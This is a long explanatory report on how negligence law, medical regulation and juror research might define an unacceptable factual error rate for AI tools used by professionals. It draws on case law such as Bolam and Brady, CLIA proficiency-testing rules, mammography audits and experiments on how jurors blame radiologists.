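# Defining an unacceptable factual error rate for AI under professional liability standards

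## How the law tells a mistake from negligence

Under professional liability law, doctors, lawyers, auditors and other skilled workers pay for harm their work causes. The injured person usually sues for negligence and has to prove that the professional was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. These professionals now use AI systems to read scans, find legal authorities and draft documents, and some of the output is false. Researchers measure how often this happens with an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of scans, claims or documents checked.

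In a negligence case, the court judges one person's conduct on one occasion. An error rate covers many occasions, so a rate of 5% is compatible with both careful and careless work on the day in question. This makes it hard to say what error rate the law would treat as unacceptable.

Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates* (2018), illustrated the mismatch with drivers. Nobody can watch the road perfectly for every second of every trip. A driver who crashes during a moment of inattention may have a record as careful as anyone could reasonably achieve, or may be careless all the time. Courts treat the two drivers alike because they examine only the moment that caused the accident. Fennell expected machines to be treated differently. When a machine has a known error rate, people tend to look at the whole pattern of outcomes and ask whether anyone could have improved it at reasonable cost (American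 lawyers call that comparison of costs the Hand formula). If nobody could, using the machine may look careful even though it occasionally causes an accident, while a person with the same record would be liable for the same accident. Fennell did not conclude that courts should start examining whole records, and saw reasons to doubt that they should.

### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has five elements. First, the professional must owe the claimant a duty of care. Hall explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that a doctor takes on this duty by beginning to treat a patient. Second, there must be a standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Third, the professional must have breached that standard by falling below it. Fourth, the breach must have caused the harm, and the ordinary test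 is whether the harm would have happened without it. Fifth, there must be a loss, such as an injury or an expense, for which a court can award money.

The claimant must prove all five elements. A radiologist who reads scans half asleep but gets them right has breached the standard, but is not liable because there is no loss. A radiologist may also misread a scan despite taking full care, and cause a terrible loss without any breach.

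In England the test for breach comes from a case John Hector Bolam brought over his treatment at a London psychiatric hospital, which he entered in 1954 (MDDUS, *A responsible body of medical men*, 2021). In 1957 the judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor who follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" is not negligent, even if other doctors would have done something different. Courts now apply this Bolam test to professionals in every field, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. In *Bolitho* the House of Lords later limited the test by requiring the professional opinion to have a logical basis. Where risks and benefits compete, the experts must have weighed them and reached a defensible conclusion.

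American courts traditionally deferred to doctors even more openly. The torts scholar William Prosser, quoted in Peters (2024), wrote that the medical profession has the privilege of setting its own legal standard simply by adopting its own practices. For other trades, custom is only evidence of what is reasonable, so a judge can hold that a whole industry is careless. That difference has begun to narrow. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice. Under the new standard, doctors must provide care that would be "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025). Custom is relevant to this standard but does not determine whether a doctor met it, according to UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard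 of Care*. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, caution that states may adopt it at different times and to different degrees, and that many courts will still rely heavily on prevailing practice.

If custom sets the standard, a hospital that tolerates the same errors from a tool as every other hospital has a strong defence. Under the 2024 standard, a court could, at least in principle, find that they all tolerate too much error.

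### A wrong answer without a breach

The Bolam test suits decisions about treatment, where two sensible doctors can disagree. It fits less well when a doctor reports what an image shows, because the answer is normally right or wrong. The High Court heard a case of this second kind in *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), and the patient lost although the diagnosis was probably wrong.

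Surgeons removed Leia Brady's appendix in May 2013. In August she returned with abdominal pain, and a scan showed a mass. The radiologist, Dr Tam, reported that the most likely explanation was omental infarction, which is dead tissue in the fatty layer that hangs in front of the bowel and usually heals by itself. A second scan in September showed that the mass had grown, and a second radiologist, Dr Jain, called for urgent further evaluation. The surgeon consulted a specialist at a larger hospital, who thought the mass looked like infarction, and the surgeon did not take a tissue sample. In February 2014 Brady needed surgery for an abscess caused by actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection.

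The judge found that the mass had probably been an infection all along, and that an early biopsy would have revealed it and spared Brady the later illness. The two sides had already agreed that her claim was worth £56,000. The judge dismissed it because none of the doctors had fallen below the standard of care.

The judge in *Brady* used an approach from *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000), a case about cervical smears that screeners had wrongly passed as clear. The court first decides, as a question of fact, what was on the slide. It then asks whether a screener using reasonable care could have failed to see it, and whether a reasonably competent screener who saw it could still have called the slide negative. Only the last two questions bear on negligence. Dr Tam had a proper basis for concluding that the mass was "most likely" an omental infarction. An expert who saw three or four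 omental infarctions a year thought the scan typical of one, while Brady's expert had seen three in a career and had put the mass in the wrong place. The words "most likely" also matched the strength of the evidence, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends.

In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), Mr Justice Kerr objected to applying *Bolam* to a pathologist who had mistaken a malignant melanoma for an ulcer. He reasoned that two experts who disagree about a diagnosis cannot both be right, so the court should choose between them. Precedent obliged him to apply *Bolam* anyway, subject to the *Bolitho* limit.

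Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025), a practitioner is negligent if they fail to use the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful practitioners would use in similar circumstances, and jurors normally have to learn what that standard is from expert witnesses. A companion jury instruction, reproduced in Forms Workflow's *505. Success Not Required*, adds that a practitioner is "not necessarily negligent" just because the treatment failed.

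Some mistakes are nearly enough on their own to prove negligence. California courts do not require expert testimony to find negligence when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The Judicial Council's jury instructions quote a 1936 decision that classed this error with the ordinary mental lapses of business life. The underlying doctrine is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), and it requires the claimant to show, among other things, that the harm would not ordinarily have happened unless someone was negligent.

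### Slips by careful people

The sponge cases raise a difficulty because careful people also forget things. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2014) imagine a motorist on a road with a limit of 70 miles per hour. The driver makes a reasonable effort to stay at 65, but the speed varies and reaches 73 just before a crash that would not have happened at 70. The driver is liable, even with proof of having slept well, checked the speedometer regularly and had fewer lapses than most people. Courts make a few exceptions, such as for sudden emergencies, but they do not usually accept the defence that a person's rate of lapses was reasonable. Cooter and Porat think they should in some circumstances.

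Cooter and Porat say that doctors are more often liable for carrying out a decision badly than for deciding badly, though they call the evidence anecdotal. In one of their cases, *Powell v. Kleinman*, a patient complained of a late diagnosis of a spinal injury. A California appeal court held that the doctors could not be liable for deciding against certain tests, but could be liable for failing to carry out a scan they had decided on. Cooter and Porat count misreading a test as a failure of execution. *Brady* is a reason not to rely too heavily on that classification, because the English judge treated a misread scan as a matter of skill and judgment and excused it.

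In a negligence case, a tool's error rate is most naturally relevant to the steps taken beforehand to prevent slips, rather than to a slip itself. It helps a good deal in judging whether a hospital was careful in choosing the tool and deciding how much to check its output, but little in judging whether anybody was careless with one particular scan. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a compatible view in July 2026. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises it as saying that professionals may be negligent for using an unsuitable model or failing to test its outputs properly. Institutions often make such decisions, though, and American malpractice law developed around one doctor and one patient. Hall, who helped to draft the 2024 restatement, quotes the drafters' admission that it only partly accounts for bad outcomes caused by poor system design.

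### Four systems that respond to errors

Negligence suits are one of four ways the law deals with professional error, and an error that has no consequences under one may have serious consequences under another.

Professional discipline exists to protect the public and maintain confidence in the profession, not to compensate patients. In Britain the General Medical Council can restrict or remove a doctor whose fitness to practise is impaired, and it considers the doctor's present fitness as well as the past mistake. In *Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008) the judge faulted a disciplinary panel for not properly considering whether the doctor's fault was easy to remedy. A serious but correctable error can therefore lead to no sanction, even if a patient could have sued over it.

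Contract law has the most obvious room for a numerical error limit. A hospital and a software supplier can agree on a maximum error rate, how to measure it, and who pays if the tool exceeds it. English law allows this, and Whittaker reports no special difficulty when the contract concerns AI. The parties can also agree that the supplier bears no responsibility at all. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports law professor Michelle Mello's advice that hospitals use their bargaining power to make developers accept a fair share of liability, and that they contract around disclaimers that shift it to users.

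Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness, though the British statute probably does not cover pure software.

### Types of error and units of count

A factual error is a false statement that someone can check against evidence. The term does not cover errors of judgment or failed forecasts. In *Brady*, calling the mass an infarction was probably a factual error. The surgeon's decision to wait was a judgment, and any expectation that the mass would shrink was a forecast.

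A fabrication is a factual error that invents something, such as a court case that nobody decided or a symptom that the patient never had. An omission leaves out a fact that the task required. Researchers disagree about whether omissions count as errors, so the answer depends on the measure used. Dr Jain's written report on the second scan listed no candidate diagnoses, which a strict marking scheme would score as an omission. The judge called the report "sub-optimal" but excused it because Dr Jain had told the surgeon the possible diagnoses in conversation.

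Severity is how much harm an error could do if nobody caught it. Mello advises hospitals to ask how likely an AI tool's output is to be wrong and, separately, how wrong it might be. A misspelled street name and a missed allergy each count as one error, though the missed allergy could do much more harm.

An error rate also needs a stated unit, because the same errors can give different rates. Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports of 20 statements each, and 20 of the 2,000 statements are false. The error rate is 1% of statements. If the 20 errors fall in 20 different reports, 20% of reports contain an error. If they all fall in one report, 1% of reports do.

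### One tool, several error rates

Classification tools, which sort cases into groups, bring a further complication. For example, a hypothetical AI tool checks 1,000 brain scans for bleeding, 50 of which contain a bleed. It flags 80 scans, 40 with a bleed and 40 without, and misses the other 10 bleeds.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 910 | 920 |
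| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool gives 40 false alarms and misses 10 bleeds in 1,000 scans, so it is wrong on 5% of them. Of its 80 alarms, 40 are wrong, a false discovery rate of 50%. Of its 920 all-clears, 10 are wrong, a false omission rate of about 1%. It misses 10 of the 50 bleeds, or 20%.

All four figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. The 50% matters to a radiologist deciding whether to drop everything for an alarm, the 1% to a patient the tool has cleared, and the 20% to someone who has a bleed. Most people would call the 5% "the error rate", but it is the least informative of the four, because a tool that never flagged anything would also be wrong on 5% of scans while missing all 50 bleeds.

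The error rates also change with the mix of patients. Suppose the same tool reads 1,000 scans from a specialist ward where 500 patients have a bleed, and it still catches 80% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on about 4% of healthy scans. It would find 400 bleeds, miss 100 and raise about 21 false alarms. The false discovery rate would fall from 50% to 5%, the false omission rate would rise from 1% to about 17%, and the share of all scans it gets wrong would rise from 5% to 12%.

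A fair comparison with people needs a human baseline, the error rate of qualified readers on the same scans, counted the same way. Where people check the tool's work, the net error rate, which counts the errors that remain after review, is closest to what patients experience. If a radiologist rechecks the 80 flagged scans in the first example, keeps all 40 real bleeds and dismisses 35 of the false alarms, then 15 errors remain and the net rate is 1.5%. Even if the radiologist dismissed every false alarm, 10 missed bleeds would remain, because nobody rechecked the 920 scans that the tool cleared.

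## Laboratory tests and mammograms: numerical limits on medical error

Negligence law sets no fixed acceptable error rate, but some areas of medicine have numerical standards. American regulators set passing scores for laboratories that test blood and for the people who read Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer. For mammograms, expert panels have published ranges of acceptable performance, but the law requires clinics only to track their results.

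### How a laboratory takes the test

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988 to make laboratory results accurate and reliable. Any laboratory that goes beyond the simplest tests must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends it samples to analyse and marks the results. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces CLIA, reports in *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) that about 36,000 laboratories came under this rule in January 2020.

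The detailed rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For routine blood chemistry, the programme sends at least five samples for each substance, at least three times a year, without telling the laboratory the correct results. The laboratory's regular staff must test the samples alongside patients' specimens, by the usual method and no more times than they would test a patient's. Laboratories may not discuss their results with each other before the reporting deadline, and one that deliberately sends its samples to another laboratory can lose its certificate for at least a year.

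The programme treats a response as correct if at least 80% of ten or more reference laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, agree on it. It then checks how far each laboratory's result is from the target value. If neither group reaches 80% agreement, the programme can leave the sample ungraded.

| Test | Allowed deviation from the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose (blood sugar) | 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater | Target 100 mg/dL: 92 to 108 passes |
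| Hemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | 8% | Target 7.0%: about 6.4% to 7.6% passes |
| Potassium | 0.3 mmol/L | Target 4.0 mmol/L: 3.7 to 4.3 passes |

Testing programmes have applied these limits since January 1, 2025. Many are tighter than the ones they replaced. Westgard's *2019 CLIA requirements* shows that the limit for albumin, a blood protein, fell from 10% to 8%, and the limit for the enzyme alkaline phosphatase fell from 30% to 20%. CMS explained that laboratory technology had become more accurate since the early 1990s. Staff at CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose the new limits based on performance data and clinical relevance, and the testing programmes tried them out on real results. The limits therefore depend on both what patients need and what laboratories can already do.

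### What an 80% pass mark means

For most tests, a laboratory passes a round if at least 80% of its results for each substance are acceptable, which usually means four out of five. The routine chemistry rule in eCFR's *Title 42* also requires 80% across the whole round. A laboratory that fails must train its staff or get technical help to correct the problem, and must keep records of the correction for two years. Two failures in a row, or two in any three rounds, count as "unsuccessful performance" and can lead to sanctions.

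CMS can respond to a first unsuccessful performance by ordering training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger or the laboratory has a poor record or cannot show that it is fixing the problem. A laboratory that loses its certificate or its Medicare payments for a test must wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row before CMS will consider reinstating it. As in the medical discipline cases, the response depends a good deal on whether the fault is easy to correct.

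The 80% mark is the passing score on a very short exam, which mostly catches laboratories in serious trouble. It does not permit a laboratory to get one patient's result in five wrong. A laboratory whose glucose results fall outside the limit one time in ten would still get at least four samples out of five right in about 92% of rounds, and its chance of failing two of any three given rounds would be only about 2%. An article in the laboratory trade magazine MLO (2025) complained that for many laboratories proficiency testing had become "a routine activity without risk of failure" and did not reflect true quality.

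### Why blood typing has a 100% mark

A laboratory that mistypes one blood sample in five scores 80% and fails. The eCFR requires a score of 100% for ABO group, D (Rh) type and compatibility testing, which checks a donor's blood against the patient's. Since January 2025, screening for unexpected antibodies has also required 100%, up from 80% (American Proficiency Institute, *2025 CLIA Changes*). The programme also needs stronger agreement on the right answer, from either all of the reference laboratories or 95% of the participants.

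The regulations do not explain the stricter mark, but the reason is fairly clear from how hospitals use the result. They rely on blood typing to choose blood for transfusion, and a transfusion of the wrong ABO group can kill, whereas a glucose reading that is 5% too high will rarely change anyone's treatment. A reported blood group is also either right or wrong, so a percentage allowance would make no sense. The mark for identifying an antibody, once the laboratory has found one, is still 80%, perhaps because a laboratory that misidentifies an antibody at least knows that the patient has one.

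A perfect score is weak evidence of a very low error rate, because a laboratory that mistyped one sample in 100 would still get all five test samples right in about 95% of rounds. In practice, the 100% pass mark means that any error the programme finds will trigger a correction.

### Pap smears and the weight of a missed cancer

CLIA goes further with Pap smears, the kind of slide at issue in *Penney*, and requires each person who reads them to be tested at least once a year. The reader has two hours to classify ten slides and needs a score of at least 90% to pass. At least three pathologists must have agreed unanimously on how to classify each slide, and a biopsy must have confirmed each one that shows cancer or precancer.

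The scoring accounts for severity. A correct answer adds ten points, and calling a high-grade lesion normal subtracts five. A supervising pathologist who gets nine slides right and calls one normal slide a high-grade lesion gets no points for that slide, totals 90 and passes. One who gets nine right but calls a high-grade lesion normal totals 85 and fails. Researchers who grade AI-written clinical notes have also tried to build severity into their scales.

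A reader who fails takes a second test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must provide training and have someone re-examine all of that person's new slides. After a third, the person must stop reading slides until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass a 20-slide test.

### Mammograms: a compulsory audit and no pass mark

A radiologist who screens mammograms does much the same job as a Pap smear reader, but American law treats the two differently. Under the mammography rules in the eCFR, each facility must follow up its positive mammograms, compare them with the pathology results, and calculate at least three figures for every radiologist and for the facility as a whole, at least once every 12 months:

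- The recall rate is the percentage of screening mammograms after which the radiologist asks for more imaging.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of women per 1,000 screened whom the radiologist flagged and whom doctors diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.
- The positive predictive value is the percentage of patients with positive mammograms who receive a cancer diagnosis within a year. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false discovery rate.

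A designated physician reviews the figures and tells each colleague their own. The rules set no minimum for any of these figures. Inspectors check that a facility has a system for recording outcomes, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). The FDA (2023) updated the regulations partly to make the audit more useful as feedback to radiologists.

The compulsory list omits sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist catches. A woman whose cancer a radiologist missed may get her diagnosis at another hospital, and the first facility may never find out. A facility that calculated sensitivity from its own records alone would therefore tend to overestimate it.

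Experts have supplied the ranges missing from the law. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2015), in *Criteria for Identifying Radiologists with Acceptable Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance*, asked six senior breast radiologists to imagine 100 colleagues and decide what performance would be minimally acceptable. The six voted independently, then saw how real radiologists performed and how many would pass, and voted again until they agreed. They understood that radiologists outside the ranges would be considered for extra training.

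| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | Acceptable recall rate | Acceptable positive predictive value of a recall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3–20% | any |
| 4 to under 6 | 3–15% | 3% or more |
| 2.5 to under 4 | 5–12% | 3–8% |

For facilities that can trace missed cancers through a registry, the panel of six leading specialists accepted a sensitivity of 80% or more if the radiologist also correctly cleared at least 85% of women without cancer. It accepted a sensitivity of 75% to 79% if the radiologist correctly cleared 88% to 97% of these women. A radiologist could therefore miss up to a quarter of cancers and still meet the panel's standard, provided the false alarm rate was low enough.

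### Too few recalls

A high recall rate means many healthy women come back for worrying and unnecessary tests. A very low one can mean that the radiologist is missing cancers, so the ranges have a lower limit as well as an upper one. An earlier version of the criteria judged each figure separately and flagged any radiologist who recalled fewer than 5% of women. The 2015 panel relaxed this for radiologists who find many cancers, since a low recall rate does little harm if they are not missing cancers.

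Specialists still disagree about the best range for recall rates. Paula Grabler and colleagues studied 188,959 mammograms from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and put the best rate at 12% to 14%, above the 5% to 12% that earlier criteria recommended (AuntMinnie's *Mammography recall rates*). They found little extra benefit beyond 14% and warned that practices below 10% risk missing many cancers (Health Imaging's *Breast imaging research team calls for raising the acceptable recall rate*). Their data came from one institution, so the study is not a strong reason to change a national range. Still, a radiologist with a recall rate of 13% could be slightly too cautious by the earlier criteria and about right by Grabler's.

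Many working radiologists fall outside the ranges. Only 40% of the 486 radiologists in the 2015 study met the older criteria on recall, detection and predictive value, and 62% met the new combined ones. *Performance Measures*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a research network that pools American screening records, reports more recent figures on 3D mammography for 165 radiologists between 2011 and 2021. Of these, 96.4% were within the acceptable range for cancer detection, but only 71.5% were for recalls. The American College of Radiology kept expert-consensus ranges in the latest edition of its reporting manual and updated the data behind them (ACR, 2025).

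Chance also makes a radiologist's cancer detection rate hard to judge, because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. In *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, Burnside, Lin and colleagues (2014) considered a radiologist who detects 4.4 cancers per 1,000 screens, the American median. They calculated that it would take 2,770 mammograms to be 95% confident that the radiologist's true rate was above 2.4, the level that marks the bottom tenth. The average American radiologist in their sources read 1,777 a year, and the legal minimum was 480. At the median rate, someone who read only the minimum would find about two cancers a year. Recalls are much more common, so 120 mammograms were enough to judge the recall rate.

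Burnside and colleagues then looked at four radiologists in one practice over three years. Two fell below the detection threshold in one of the years, but all four were clearly adequate when the three years were combined. An employer acting on a single year's results would have sent two competent radiologists for retraining.

### The conditions behind a workable number

The limits for blood tests and Pap smears work because everyone involved agrees on the right answer, the examiner controls the samples, and the unit being counted is fixed in advance. Mammography audits have an agreed answer (whether cancer is diagnosed within a year) and fixed units such as cancers found per 1,000 screens, but they lack controlled samples. Each radiologist sees a different mix of women, whose ages, family histories and previous screening all affect the figures. This is probably much of the reason regulators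 can bar a person from reading Pap smears for a low score on a standard set of slides, while a poor mammography audit normally leads to a conversation and perhaps some training.

AI tools that sort scans could meet all three conditions. An examiner could assemble mammograms or brain scans with confirmed diagnoses, fix the proportion that show disease, and count errors per scan. Small samples would also be less of a problem, because a tool used across a hospital network might read 2,770 mammograms in a few weeks. But an updated version would need a new record, since its error rate may differ.

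Some writing tasks also qualify. A checker can compare a drug dose in an AI-written letter with the patient's chart, compare a revenue figure in a research note with the company's accounts, or look up whether a cited court case exists. Each check has a definite answer, so the checker can count errors per dose, figure or citation.

A summary of a long consultation is much harder to mark. Two good doctors would include different facts, so a marker has no single correct version to compare it with. An unsettled legal question may have no agreed answer at all. A programme that followed the CLIA approach could leave such items ungraded, which is honest, but its error rate would then cover only work that is easy to mark, and the most harmful mistakes could well be in the rest.

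The CLIA rule that laboratories must handle test samples the same way as routine ones would also be worth copying. A developer does roughly what that rule forbids by measuring an AI system with carefully tuned instructions, taking the best of several attempts, or using questions that appeared in the training data. The measured error rate will then probably be lower than the one users experience.

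### Missed benchmarks in a negligence claim

No well-known court decision appears to treat a missed laboratory or mammography benchmark as sufficient proof of negligence. A patient's lawyer could still find evidence, at least against a laboratory, because CLIA provides for the release of proficiency results on request. American courts also sometimes treat the breach of a safety regulation as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself.

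A laboratory that fails one round of proficiency testing and corrects the problem has done what the regulations ask, so there may be no breach. Even repeated failures would not prove that a particular patient's result was wrong. The mammography ranges are weaker evidence still, since they were designed to identify radiologists who might need training. More than a quarter of radiologists fall outside the range for recalls, so it would be hard to argue that no competent radiologist works that way. A detection rate below the range would be stronger evidence, because fewer than 4% of the BCSC's radiologists had one, but a court would need several years of data to rule out bad luck.

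A benchmark is likely to carry more weight against an institution that knew about poor results and did nothing. If a laboratory fails two rounds of potassium testing, ignores the failures, and then reports a dangerously wrong potassium level, the claimant can point to a specific careless decision that preceded the error. A hospital that kept using an AI tool after its own audit showed a rising miss rate would be in a similar position.

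## The missed scan: how jurors respond to an AI's error rate

Leonard Berlin, an American radiologist who has written extensively on malpractice, put radiologists' error rate at 3% to 4% in an ordinary day's work and 25% to 30% in retrospective research in Radiology Business' *Q&A with Leonard Berlin, MD*. He called the lower figure the realistic one.

In one early study, radiologists misread 33% of films when every film contained an abnormality, according to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*. In everyday practice, which mixes normal and abnormal films, the rate is about 4%. Much of the difference comes from which films are counted. If a radiologist reads 1,000 films, 120 of them abnormal, and misses the abnormality on 40, the error rate is 33% of the abnormal films but 4% of all films.

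The error rate also depends on how serious a mistake must be to count. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked trainees' overnight reports on 993 urgent CT and MRI scans. They disagreed with some part of 14.5% of the reports. The disagreement would have changed the patient's treatment in 5.6% of reports and was major in 1.8%. Fully qualified radiologists would probably make fewer errors.

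*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016), a review by the radiologist Adrian Brady, covered studies going back to 1949 and found similar error rates across decades and types of scan. Brady thought it far-fetched to blame all the mistakes on bad radiologists. Some 60% to 80% of the errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist did not notice something that people can see in retrospect. In the rest, the radiologist saw the abnormality but misunderstood it, as Dr Tam probably did with Leia Brady's mass in *Brady v Southend*.

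### What people see once they know

In a 1993 study that Adrian Brady cites, reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms, while those who knew about the later findings saw signs on 75%. On about a third of the mammograms, the cancer was apparent only to someone who already knew about it.

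Expert witnesses in a malpractice trial usually know the outcome. *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* describes an experiment that imitated this, in which 12 radiologists read the same 40 chest images twice. The first time, they knew only that the patients had a cough. Two weeks later, researchers told them that every patient had developed a lung tumour, and in which lobe, although half of the images were normal. On the second reading, the radiologists raised more false alarms in the lobe they had been told about and fewer elsewhere, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (2016). Their overall ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones did not change. With only 12 readers, this is weaker evidence than the mammogram comparison.

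Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, tested whether knowing about an abnormality changes what radiologists see as well as what they decide. Maryellen Giger, who edits the journal that published the study, took the results to mean that it does (Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'*). If so, an honest expert witness cannot correct for hindsight just by trying to ignore the outcome.

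### The defence that careful radiologists miss things too

A radiologist who missed something can argue that competent colleagues miss such things too. This argument succeeded in *Department of Regulation & Licensing v. State Medical Examining Board* (1997), a disciplinary case that applied the civil malpractice standard. Dr George Farley had overlooked a bone fragment on a knee X-ray and a tumour on a colon X-ray. Wisconsin's medical board found that the average radiologist should have detected both, but still dismissed the case. The state Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal.

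The court reasoned that "average" and "reasonable" are different standards, because half of all doctors fall below the average without being negligent. It added that the legal test is whether a radiologist used proper care, and that a radiologist can do so and still miss an abnormality. All the experts agreed that radiologists can make such errors without being negligent. The state's own expert thought the abnormalities were fairly obvious, but had no evidence that Farley read the films carelessly.

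The court did not hold that a perceptual error can never be negligent, and it stressed that the board had not found the abnormalities obvious. The state had cited a Wisconsin jury instruction about people with a duty to keep a lookout, under which someone who misses what is in plain sight is as negligent as someone who never looked. The judges declined to decide whether that rule applies to doctors.

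Juries are harder to persuade than medical boards that a missed finding was excusable. Berlin, quoted by Adrian Brady, wrote that once lay jurors can see the abnormality for themselves, "it is not easy to convince them" that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it, especially if the patient died of it. *The $16.7 million x-ray* (Jha, 2014) describes how a Massachusetts jury awarded that sum to the daughter of a woman who died of lung cancer at 47 after a radiologist missed it on a chest X-ray.

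Statistics have not helped defendants much. Sagar Kulkarni and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over missed lung cancers and concluded that the known limits of chest X-rays, which fail to show up to 25% of cancers, do not work as a defence (Morton, in *Do courts recognize the limitations of chest x-ray for lung cancer?*). The figures describe populations, and the patient in court may differ from the average.

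A defendant could get better evidence about a disputed scan by mixing it in with others, showing them all to 20 radiologists who do not know the outcome, and counting how many miss the abnormality. Smith and Coll (2005), in *Error of Perception or Perception of Error*, reviewed more than 300 published American opinions in radiology malpractice cases from the previous 50 years and found none in which either side had relied on a blinded reading. In the vast majority, the only evidence of a breach was expert opinion.

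### Five versions of the same mistake

When an AI system also reads a scan, jurors can compare the radiologist with it. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested the effect of this comparison in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Of these, 652 read a short vignette about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read one about a missed lung cancer. In both, the patient or family sued. Participants answered only one question, given in Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

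The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In the control version the radiologist used no AI. In two versions the AI missed the abnormality too, and in one of these participants also learned that the tool's false omission rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of its all-clears are wrong. In the other two the AI caught the abnormality and the radiologist did not, and in one of these participants learned that the false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of its alarms are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results:

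| Version | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, a radiologist who overruled a correct AI fared much worse than one who had no AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 100 experiments. Agreement from an AI that was also wrong did not clearly help or hurt. Disclosing the 50% false discovery rate cut the share of jurors siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. This removed the penalty for overruling the AI, but the result was not significantly different from having no AI. Disclosing the 1% false omission rate did leave the radiologist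 better off than having no AI, with only 34.0% of jurors siding with the patient.

In the cancer case, disclosure moved opinion in the same direction, but only by six or seven percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers suggested that participants might have perceived the severity of the two conditions differently. The effect is clear in only one of the two cases, which is too little evidence to assume that disclosing an error rate helps radiologists in general.

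### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team published a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, which dissolves clots but can make a bleed much worse, so they ordered a CT scan first. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

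Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it without the AI, then again with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. In the single-read group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment for a radiologist with no AI.

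The scan, the AI's result and the harm were the same in both versions. Arguably the double reader did worse, having missed the bleed twice. The participants apparently gave credit for procedure, which is close to what jurors must judge under negligence law. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a single read may look like passive deference to the AI, but that explanation fits poorly because the single reader overruled the AI. Participants may instead have suspected that a radiologist who looked only once had brushed the warning aside. The researchers did not ask them for their reasons.

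A real case suggests that evidence of careless procedure can be costly. A radiologist missed a brain bleed in a patient on blood thinners, who died the next day. The family's lawyer obtained computer logs showing that the radiologist spent an average of half a second on each of almost 700 head and neck CTs, and the radiologist settled for $2 million (Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers*). Kulkarni and colleagues objected that juries have no yardstick for judging reading times, which is fair. They also objected that reading speed has no bearing on the quality of care, which is hard to defend when the average is half a second.

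Double reading takes time, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes it as a trade-off that each practice has to weigh for itself. The experiment measured blame, not accuracy, so it provides no evidence that a second look catches more bleeds. It also did not test whether a double read protects the radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

### Whether the error rate informs jurors or excuses the radiologist

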